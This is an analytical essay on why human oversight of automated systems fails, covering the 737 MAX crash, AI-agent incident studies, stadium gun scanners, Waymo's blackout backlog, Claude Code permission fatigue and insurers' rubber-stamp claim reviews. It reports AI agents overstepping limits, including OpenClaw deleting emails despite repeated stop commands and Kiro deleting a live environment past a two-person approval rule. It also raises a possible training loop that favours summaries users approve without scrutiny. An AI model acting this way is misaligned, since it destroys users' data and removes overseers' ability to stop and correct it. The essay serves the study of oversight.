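Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done to prevent the crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed only Boeing and held that MCAS had put the plane into an "unrecoverable" dive. The American NTSB had commented on the draft that proper handling under the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". The Ethiopian bureau left those comments out of its report and linked only to an outdated version, according to Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised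 US and French investigators*, and the NTSB (2022) published them itself that December.

In further comments, the NTSB (2023) argued that a bird had probably struck the sensor, and that airlines had had information about MCAS for four months before the crash. The cause of the sensor fault makes little difference to what the pilots could do, because the software would have reacted the same way to any similar false reading. The information matters more, because it means that this crew, unlike Lion Air's, at least had access to the right instructions.

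Both sides have a national interest, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is American. But the French investigators also criticised the Ethiopian report's treatment of the crew's performance, and France, home of Boeing's rival Airbus, had no obvious reason to protect Boeing.

The strongest point against the crew is that they left the engines close to take-off power, and the plane exceeded its maximum operating speed. The force of the air on the tail grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it about doubles when a plane flies 40% faster. If the pilots had throttled back early and used the electric motors to bring the nose up before switching them off, they might have been able to turn the wheel. But they would have had to work this out within a few minutes of take-off, near the ground, with false warnings going off and the nose dropping.

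As with the Uber car in Tempe, the result of the substitution test depends on when the substitute takes over. A very good crew in control from take-off might have saved the plane, but once it was flying that fast, nobody could have saved it by turning the wheel. Another crew had landed the Lion Air plane safely with the same fault the day before it crashed, so recovery was possible, at least at a lower speed. However, one success and two crashes are not good evidence that an ordinary competent crew would probably have managed it. Boeing's instructions relied on a wheel that might not turn in the very situation where pilots would need it.

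### What 695 incidents with AI agents record

Users of AI agents have a similar problem with controls, on a smaller scale. The study by Wang and colleagues includes many such cases. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, by product name, tag and words in the title, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded 255, mostly because no real agent was involved, and kept 695.

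They checked 280 of the records the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the remaining records would contain about 230 more, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of the relevant cases in the two databases. None of the 23 required a new category.

Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, then grouped the descriptions into 12 failure modes, revising the groups over more than 16 rounds. They also rated the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if a person took part in every step, and high if the agent made and carried out decisions by itself between human inputs.

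| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **While the agent works** | | |
| People don't know it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Nobody can tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
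| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| Somebody tries to stop it or take over, and fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| Old permissions carry over to new tasks | 44 | 28 |
| The user becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

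The rows add up to more than 695 because one incident can belong to several modes.

In the 42 incidents with a failed stop, somebody had noticed the problem and acted. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. In other cases the user had no suitable control. A German man's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music played until the police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

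Failures that became visible too late, such as the PocketOS deletion, make up the most lopsided row, with 54 of the 60 incidents involving high autonomy. This fits the idea that an agent working alone finishes the harmful step before anybody can react. But it also follows partly from how the researchers defined autonomy, since a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object.

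Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, because the counts don't measure how common each failure is. The databases probably contain too many severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, and companies rarely publish the failures they catch themselves. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so comparing them with low-autonomy incidents partly means comparing new products with old ones. Neither database records whether there was an approval step or whether anybody could have undone the damage, so we can't use them to estimate how often a person could have changed the outcome.

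### The inbox and the second signature

One of the 42 failed stops involved an unusually well-qualified operator, a director at Meta who works on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. She was using an agent called OpenClaw when it began deleting the emails in her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program there, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

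In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the human can write a special stop symbol at any query, and the machine halts as soon as it reads it. In many real agents, the user's "stop" is just another message in the conversation, which the agent has to read, interpret and comply with. Wang and colleagues make the same point about prohibitions that users type in beforehand, which an agent weighs against its other instructions. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

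Another user with only a phone would also have failed to stop the agent. The director could have withheld permission to delete emails or tried the agent on an unimportant account first, as a cautious user might have done. But most people would expect a stop command to work, and she had no reason to think she needed to be near her computer.

In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro caused an outage when it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Kiro had inherited the access of the engineer who assigned it a bug. The rule that two people must approve a change to a live system didn't stop it, though that control should not have depended on the agent's cooperation.

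Wang and colleagues, who take the case from the AIAAIC repository, think the agent inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. In their view, the system therefore acted as if the engineer had made a decision that the engineer was no longer making. Their summary leaves open whether the engineer's account was exempt from the second approval or the agent bypassed it some other way. If the account was exempt, the engineer could have deleted a live environment without a second approval even before the agent was introduced, although an engineer might have hesitated to do so.

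A second engineer who would have refused the change had no chance to. A rule that requires two people works only if the system checks that two people have decided, and an account's access rights can't show that. According to Wang and colleagues, the disruption was at least the second of its kind within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

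## Too many cases and too many false alarms

An operator who would handle any single case well may still fail when hundreds arrive. If nearly all of them are harmless, the operator learns to expect that the next one will be too. The operator also has to hurry or let people wait when cases arrive faster than anyone can check them.

### How a good scanner produces mostly false alarms

Suppose that 50,000 people visit a stadium and two of them carry a firearm. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, is one in 25,000. A scanner at the gates raises an alarm for 95% of armed visitors (its detection rate) and for 5% of unarmed ones (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented, but most buyers would consider such a scanner good.

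- Correct alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 49,998 × 0.05 ≈ 2,500

The precision of an alarm is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 1.9 ÷ 2,501.8, or 0.076%, which means that about one alarm in 1,300 is for a gun. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

precision = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The same scanner would do far better in a crowd with more guns:

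| Armed visitors | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25,000 | 1.9 | 2,500 | 0.076% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47.5 | 2,498 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,750 | 2,250 | 68% |

A manufacturer can't promise what share of a machine's alarms will be correct without knowing where the customer will use the machine. A heart monitor whose alarms are usually right in intensive care may be wrong nearly every time on a ward of healthier patients.

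Improving the scanner also helps less than one might expect. Half of the stadium's alarms would be correct only if the scanner raised a false alarm for no more than about one in 26,000 unarmed visitors. A less sensitive setting would reduce false alarms, but more guns would pass without an alarm.

### Why guards stop searching properly

A guard at this stadium who assumes every alarm is false will be right about 1,300 times for each time they are wrong. That assumption is reasonable, and more training wouldn't change that.

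The alarm is still useful, because a flagged visitor is 19 times as likely to be armed as a visitor chosen at random. Since an armed visitor could kill many people, the stadium has good reason to search everyone the scanner flags. But guards have to search about 1,300 people for each gun, so a careful search almost always finds nothing, just as a careless one would.

A gun has to trigger the scanner before a guard can find it, so the two detection rates multiply. If the scanner detects 95% of guns and a thorough search finds 95% of those, together they stop about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). If the guards take only a quick look and find 20%, the total falls to 19%. On a night when nobody brings a gun, the stadium's managers can't tell from the results whether the searches were thorough or quick.

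Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, describes the same process in hospital emergency rooms (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He says new staff run to every beeping machine, keep finding that the patient is fine, and eventually stop responding. He offers this as an illustration and gives no figures. Amazon sells AI agents, so it benefits if customers stop insisting on human checks. Unlike stadium guards, who may never find out that they let an armed visitor through, hospital staff can look at the patient and learn within seconds whether an alarm was false.

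### The Melbourne Cricket Ground

On 3 April 2025, two men carried loaded guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where about 82,000 people were watching a football match. The ground had installed AI scanners called Evolv Express in 2024. Visitors walk through them without emptying their pockets, and guards search only the people the scanners flag. The scanners flagged both men, but the guards let them in.

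The police found the guns because of how the men behaved inside. According to the football league's website (AFL, 2025), the men refused to leave when security staff asked them to, and officers then searched them. Cosoleto reports in *Man jailed for bringing loaded firearm into packed MCG* that a magistrate sentenced one man to 22 months in prison. The other received 21 months and appealed.

SEN's *Guns at the footy* (2025) reported that the first explanation was human error. Stuart Fox, chief executive of the club that runs the ground, said the scanners had identified "items of concern" but the manual search had not been thorough enough. Andrew Dillon, the league's chief executive, also blamed guards for failing to search the men thoroughly after the alert. Neither statement makes clear whether anyone used a handheld detector on the men.

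The day after the match, Robertson and Chwasta (2025), in *Security Breach at MCG Raises Questions About AI Screening Technology*, quoted Conor Healy of IPVM, a group that assesses security equipment, who gave a different explanation. He said Evolv's scanners have a false-alarm rate of between 5% and 60%, depending on how sensitive the customer makes them. Healy said that a guard who eventually skips a search after so many harmless alarms has made a human error, "but another term for it is operator fatigue". He added that guards facing a big crowd might not have time for a full search.

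A rough calculation supports the point about time. Evolv advertises that a two-lane scanner can screen up to 4,000 people an hour, according to Information Age's *AI scanners not to blame for guns incident says MCG*. If a proper search takes 30 seconds (an assumed figure), a scanner running at full speed would need this many guards:

| False-alarm rate | Alarms an hour | Guards needed for searches |
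|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 2 |
| 20% | 800 | 7 |
| 60% | 2,400 | 20 |

Healy didn't know which setting the Melbourne ground used, and the club declined to tell reporters whether it had cut its security staff since buying the scanners. Evolv had advertised in 2020 that customers could reduce screening costs by up to 70%. The US Federal Trade Commission later sued the company over its claims about scanners in schools. In a settlement in late 2024, Evolv admitted nothing but accepted restrictions on what it may claim about its scanners, including how well they ignore harmless objects, which stadium operators need to know to decide how many guards to hire.

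Neil Fergus, a security consultant who has worked on 11 Olympic Games, told Robertson and Chwasta that a properly calibrated scanner produces very few false alarms, and that if guards get many, somebody is using the system wrongly. But with 82,000 visitors, even a false-alarm rate of 1% means 820 searches. Fergus also recalled that families had waited for an hour and a half at the 2018 Commonwealth Games on Australia's Gold Coast, and that the organisers shortened the queues partly by searching people less rigorously.

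A guard who searched either man properly would very probably have found a loaded gun, so the operators could have prevented these two failures. It's unclear whether the guards could have searched everybody that carefully, because the club hasn't published the number of alarms or guards. Two misses on one night suggest that quick searches were normal, unless the men came in together past the same guard. Fox also announced more extensive manual searches at the next matches and warned fans to expect delays, so the earlier searches had evidently let people in faster than thorough ones would have.

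John Bigelow, who edits a security trade magazine, concludes in Security Solutions Media's *Weapons, Warnings and Walkthroughs* (2025) that the public can have two of fast entry, cheap tickets and world-class security. The guards at the gate do not decide any of the three.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose ten workers answer requests from machines, and each request takes one worker 30 seconds. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes for an answer. Even if new requests then fall to 15 a minute, the workers need another half hour to clear the queue.

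All ten workers may have done their jobs perfectly. They could have prevented the queue by spending 24 seconds on each request instead of 30. A manager who watches only the waiting times would be pleased, and nobody would notice what the workers had skipped until a request needed the extra six seconds.

Waits begin to grow before the workers reach their limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of about 4 seconds at 15 requests a minute and about 50 seconds at 19. A company that keeps its workers busy 95% of the time saves money but has almost no spare capacity.

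### The San Francisco blackout

The formula assumes that one request doesn't make another more likely. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog left some cars waiting for answers, which made the traffic jams worse.

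Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of cars stalled and some blocked emergency vehicles.

A company that plans for ordinary days won't be ready for a surge in requests. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help about once an hour, at different times. Ten workers can handle the resulting 17 requests a minute if each worker answers two a minute. If a blackout makes all 1,000 cars send requests within ten minutes, 100 arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 800 are waiting, and the last car will get its answer 40 minutes later.

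Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the length of the delays. Total workload probably doesn't explain the backlog by itself. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 workers, the number Waymo had on duty two months later, could have handled them in about 50 minutes. More likely, the requests came in bunches, took much longer than 30 seconds each, or went to only some of the staff.

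The order in which workers answer can also matter. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some cars were blocking others. If the first car in the queue can't move until the tenth has moved, answering them in order achieves nothing. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would cause. He also considers whether the cars lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports a backlog but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

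The workers answering requests that day could not have prevented the jam by being more careful, and more care might have lengthened the queue. The harm from a delay depends largely on what the machine does while it waits. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora requires its self-driving trucks to stay safe if no remote worker answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A remote worker has much less time to respond when a car is waiting in the middle of an intersection.

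### How many vehicles each remote worker covers

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how often their remote workers step in and how many vehicles each worker covers. His office found that all seven refused to disclose how often workers step in, and its report gives no number of workers per vehicle for any company.

Aurora's reply lists the subjects its internal policies cover but doesn't give a ratio. The replies Markey published from May Mobility, Motional and Nuro don't give one either. May Mobility called the information confidential because competitors could use it.

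Waymo has about 70 workers on duty for its 3,000 vehicles. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute, or one request per car every 21 minutes. Their capacity is probably lower because the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, but not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once.

The number of vehicles per worker matters most when every car asks for help at once. With 43 cars per worker and 30 seconds per answer, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. According to Human Progress (2026), a website that promotes optimism about technology, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule. With three vehicles per operator, the last car would wait 90 seconds. In *Remote assistance operators*, Donnelly mentions proposed US legislation that would limit how many vehicles one worker may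 oversee. A limit would shorten the wait after a blackout, but on most days companies would be paying many people to sit idle, and people who watch for rare events have trouble staying attentive. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead suggests requiring companies to have backup remote staff for emergencies.

### Permission requests from AI agents

A single AI agent can overload its user in much the same way. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

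Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

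People may be reading carefully even if they approve almost every command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a larger task, so they do object when asked about what they want. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous command.

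Anthropic therefore tested this directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A second program that automatically checks each command before the agent runs it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

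The experiment is close to a substitution test with 1,053 substitutes, and 910 of them made the same mistake. A user who approves a dangerous command in these conditions has done what most competent people would do. The danger was visible on the screen, though, so a user who read the request had a chance to catch it.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and probably wanted to finish the task. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who approve everything get there sooner. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session, before the testers had had much time to tire.

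Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

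### Asking less often

One remedy is to ask operators fewer questions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for Claude Code. The check lets commands that look safe run and blocks risky ones, usually without involving the user. After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests for confirmation.

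A system that asks for approval less often may fail to ask about the one action that matters. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of them, while the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is too small a gain to justify interrupting everyone all day.

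However, the experiment shows only how the check handled dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. To judge the automated check, a user also needs its false-alarm rate on ordinary commands. Anthropic reported a rate of about 0.4% in real use when it described how it built the check. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions have included a blocked command, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session in which the check assesses 26 commands also has about a 10% chance of including a blocked one.

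An automated check may also fail more uniformly than people do. If it misses a certain kind of dangerous command, it will probably miss it for thousands of users, none of whom will be asked to approve the command. When every user sees every command, somebody may eventually notice the problem and report it.

A compromise would be to ask the user only about commands that the check flags as risky. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the others. The user would get about 49 requests instead of 10,000, and about nine would be for dangerous commands. Precision would rise from 0.1% to about 18%.

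That still leaves more than four false alarms for each correct one. If users refused 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, as the testers did early in a session, they would stop about 15% of all dangerous commands (0.89 × 0.17), compared with the 13.6% the testers stopped when the agent asked about everything. Reducing the number of requests would achieve little unless people also read them more carefully, which they might do if requests were rare and explained what was at risk. Anthropic mostly avoids the problem by having the check block the command, and the agent then looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

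For Waymo, the risk of sending fewer requests depends on how often a remote worker tells a car at a dark intersection not to go. If that happens once in 100,000 requests, the company can safely drop most of them, but if it happens once in 50, it has a good reason to hire more people. Markey asked the companies how often the remote worker's input changes what the vehicle does, and neither Aurora nor May Mobility gave a figure. Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include one either. The number of requests alone isn't enough to decide whether to send fewer, since the request about the school bus in Austin was worth making even though the worker answered it wrongly.

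Designers can also decide when to ask for human approval by how much harm a mistake would do, rather than how likely a mistake is. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when the automated check is on. Asking only about high-stakes changes keeps the number of requests small, but somebody has to recognise which changes are high-stakes. The founder of PocketOS would surely have reviewed a command to delete his live database, but he didn't know that the token his agent had found could be used to delete anything.

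## Attention, skill and targets in the supervising job

An operator who handles only the rare, difficult cases has to be good at them but gets little practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in control systems for factories and aircraft, and explained how a job can cause the lapses that an investigator later calls human error.

### What automation leaves for people to do

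Bainbridge says designers automate a process because people seem slow and unreliable. But designers can automate only the tasks somebody knows how to specify, so the operator gets whatever is left, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

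Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do that.

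Operators get less practice at handling failures as machines become more reliable. An operator whose machine fails once a week gets about 50 chances a year to practise, while one whose machine fails every five years gets about eight in a 40-year career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that would be too risky.

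Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in monitoring. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it can hardly rely on human judgement to decide which of the computer's decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", which is a fair description when the only way to check a decision is to make it again, but goes too far when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't have written a report, for example, can still look up its references.

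### How long people can keep watching

Some operators don't take over because they don't notice the problem. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, writes that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

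Operators still notice faults after half an hour, which is only a rough limit, but even a partial decline in attention matters over a whole shift. In an invented example, an operator who notices 90% of faults in the first half hour and 70% after that will notice about 71% over eight hours. Two equally good operators who swap every half hour would notice 90%, if each break fully restored their attention. The operator can't make this improvement, because someone else draws up the rota.

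Attention can also decline when operators are busy. This may have happened to the testers in Anthropic's experiment who had already answered dozens of permission requests.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This differs from boredom, but a badly designed job can have both problems. The Uber operator in Tempe, for instance, had long uneventful drives to watch and a tablet to use.

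Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which can also make people miss problems the machine hasn't flagged. They found that this bias affected teams too, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Training that doesn't eliminate these errors may still make them rarer. But a company that responds to an accident by telling staff to stay alert has little reason to expect much improvement. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both automation complacency and automation bias by how people distribute their attention. Someone with three tasks, one of which a machine nearly always gets right, has a good reason to attend to the other two. An employer could change that by taking one of the tasks away.

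### Endoscopists before and after AI

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the large bowel, done partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors worked without the software once they had become used to it.

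Researchers compared examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced it. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced endoscopists performed all 1,443 of these examinations. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. HMP Global Learning Network reports that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or very large. At the measured rates, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

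The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the fall in detection. The patients examined without AI may also have had fewer adenomas to find, if doctors tended to use it on people they thought likely to have them. The odds of a detection were 3.6 times as high in patients of 60 or over as in younger ones. But the odds after the introduction of AI were about 0.73 times as high as before, and adjusting for age and sex lowered that figure to 0.69, so a younger group of patients doesn't explain the fall.

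It's less clear that the doctors lost skill. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that overreliance on AI might explain part of the decline. A doctor who has become used to a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly without it but still recognise an adenoma as well as ever. The detection rate can't distinguish this change of habit, which is perhaps easier to reverse, from a loss of skill. The study also covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors, so it doesn't show what happens to trainees who have used AI from the start.

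The evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal comment, interprets the results of another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such software go on learning. Skill loss in endoscopy is therefore a plausible risk supported by one worrying study, but it is not yet established.

If the decline is real, the doctors probably couldn't have noticed it themselves. The 19 endoscopists performed an average of 76 of these examinations each. If half came before the AI and half after, a typical doctor would have found adenomas in about 11 patients in the first period and eight or nine in the second. A difference of two or three patients is well within chance variation. The hospital could see the pattern by combining everyone's results, but only if it kept checking how its doctors performed without AI.

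### Overseers of AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" and blame this on how companies now build and deploy agents.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's user, while trying to get something done, also has to grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. People under that load fall back on quick judgements. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes such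 shortcuts as ways of managing the tradeoffs and difficulties of oversight.

Users who supervise an agent do less of the work that would teach them to recognise a mistake. Experts get out of practice, and people who learn a task with an agent from the start may never become good enough to check the agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Companies train AI models partly on human feedback, and many judge their agents by whether users approve of the results. Suppose users reject a flawed plan 30% of the time when an agent shows them the details, but 10% of the time when it shows them a smooth summary. If the company counts approvals as success, training will favour the summary. Users then get summaries that are easier to approve without thinking, and their approvals become even less informative.

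The evidence in this position paper is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a potential one and don't demonstrate it in a real product. Some of their evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay isn't the same as overseeing an agent.

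Much of the evidence on skill also concerns people who have stopped doing a task themselves, which suggests that they lose skill from lack of practice rather than from overseeing. An overseer who still did some of the work by hand might keep the necessary skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended some manual control in each shift, so the practical advice is the same whichever of the two causes the loss.

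They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. Studies that followed the same users for months and regularly tested them on planted errors would provide much better evidence.

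Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs may not solve the problem, because users need judgement to make use of an explanation and their judgement may already have weakened. They add that no improvement to the screen can make up for an overlong session or an unqualified reviewer. The employer decides how long sessions last, who does the reviewing and what targets operators have to meet.

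### Cigna's claim reviews

The American health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx that checks each test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that company doctors were signing off the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

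Laws and regulations in many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the doctor could have spent only about 9.5 seconds on each claim. Fatigue and bias hardly matter at that speed, because even a rested, unbiased doctor couldn't read the files. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for two months.

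The savings depended on that speed. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to turn down about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per claim, and it went ahead. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna would probably have lost money on these denials if it had reviewed the claims properly.

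Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also said that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as denying claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse payment for care that patients didn't need.

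The lack of a review does harm when the list is wrong, as it was for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose claim for a $350 blood test Cigna denied as medically unnecessary. The test had found the vitamin D deficiency that his own doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer overturned it, seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it would rarely have learned of such mistakes.

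### A target of 1%

A target can have a similar effect on staff who do look at each case. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed an algorithm called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to documents obtained by the health news site STAT and described in the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. It narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Employees who didn't comply could lose their jobs, according to an Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series.

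For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The award entry describes the target as an overall one, which would allow one patient to stay longer if others left early. But a case manager with 30 such patients would have a margin of only six days in total, and a single patient who needed ten more days would exceed it. The case manager could have all the relevant information, recognise that the prediction was wrong and still have a strong reason to follow it.

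STAT reporters Ross and Herman report that a prediction of 16.6 days appeared in the assessment of a patient named Walter. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage.

UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide" and doesn't make coverage decisions, as Kelly reports in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. That can be literally true even if the target existed. But if staff risk their jobs by departing from the tool's advice, that advice largely determines the result.

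The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), they allege that the company deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion. A naviHealth spokesperson said the lawsuit has no merit, according to The Hospitalist.

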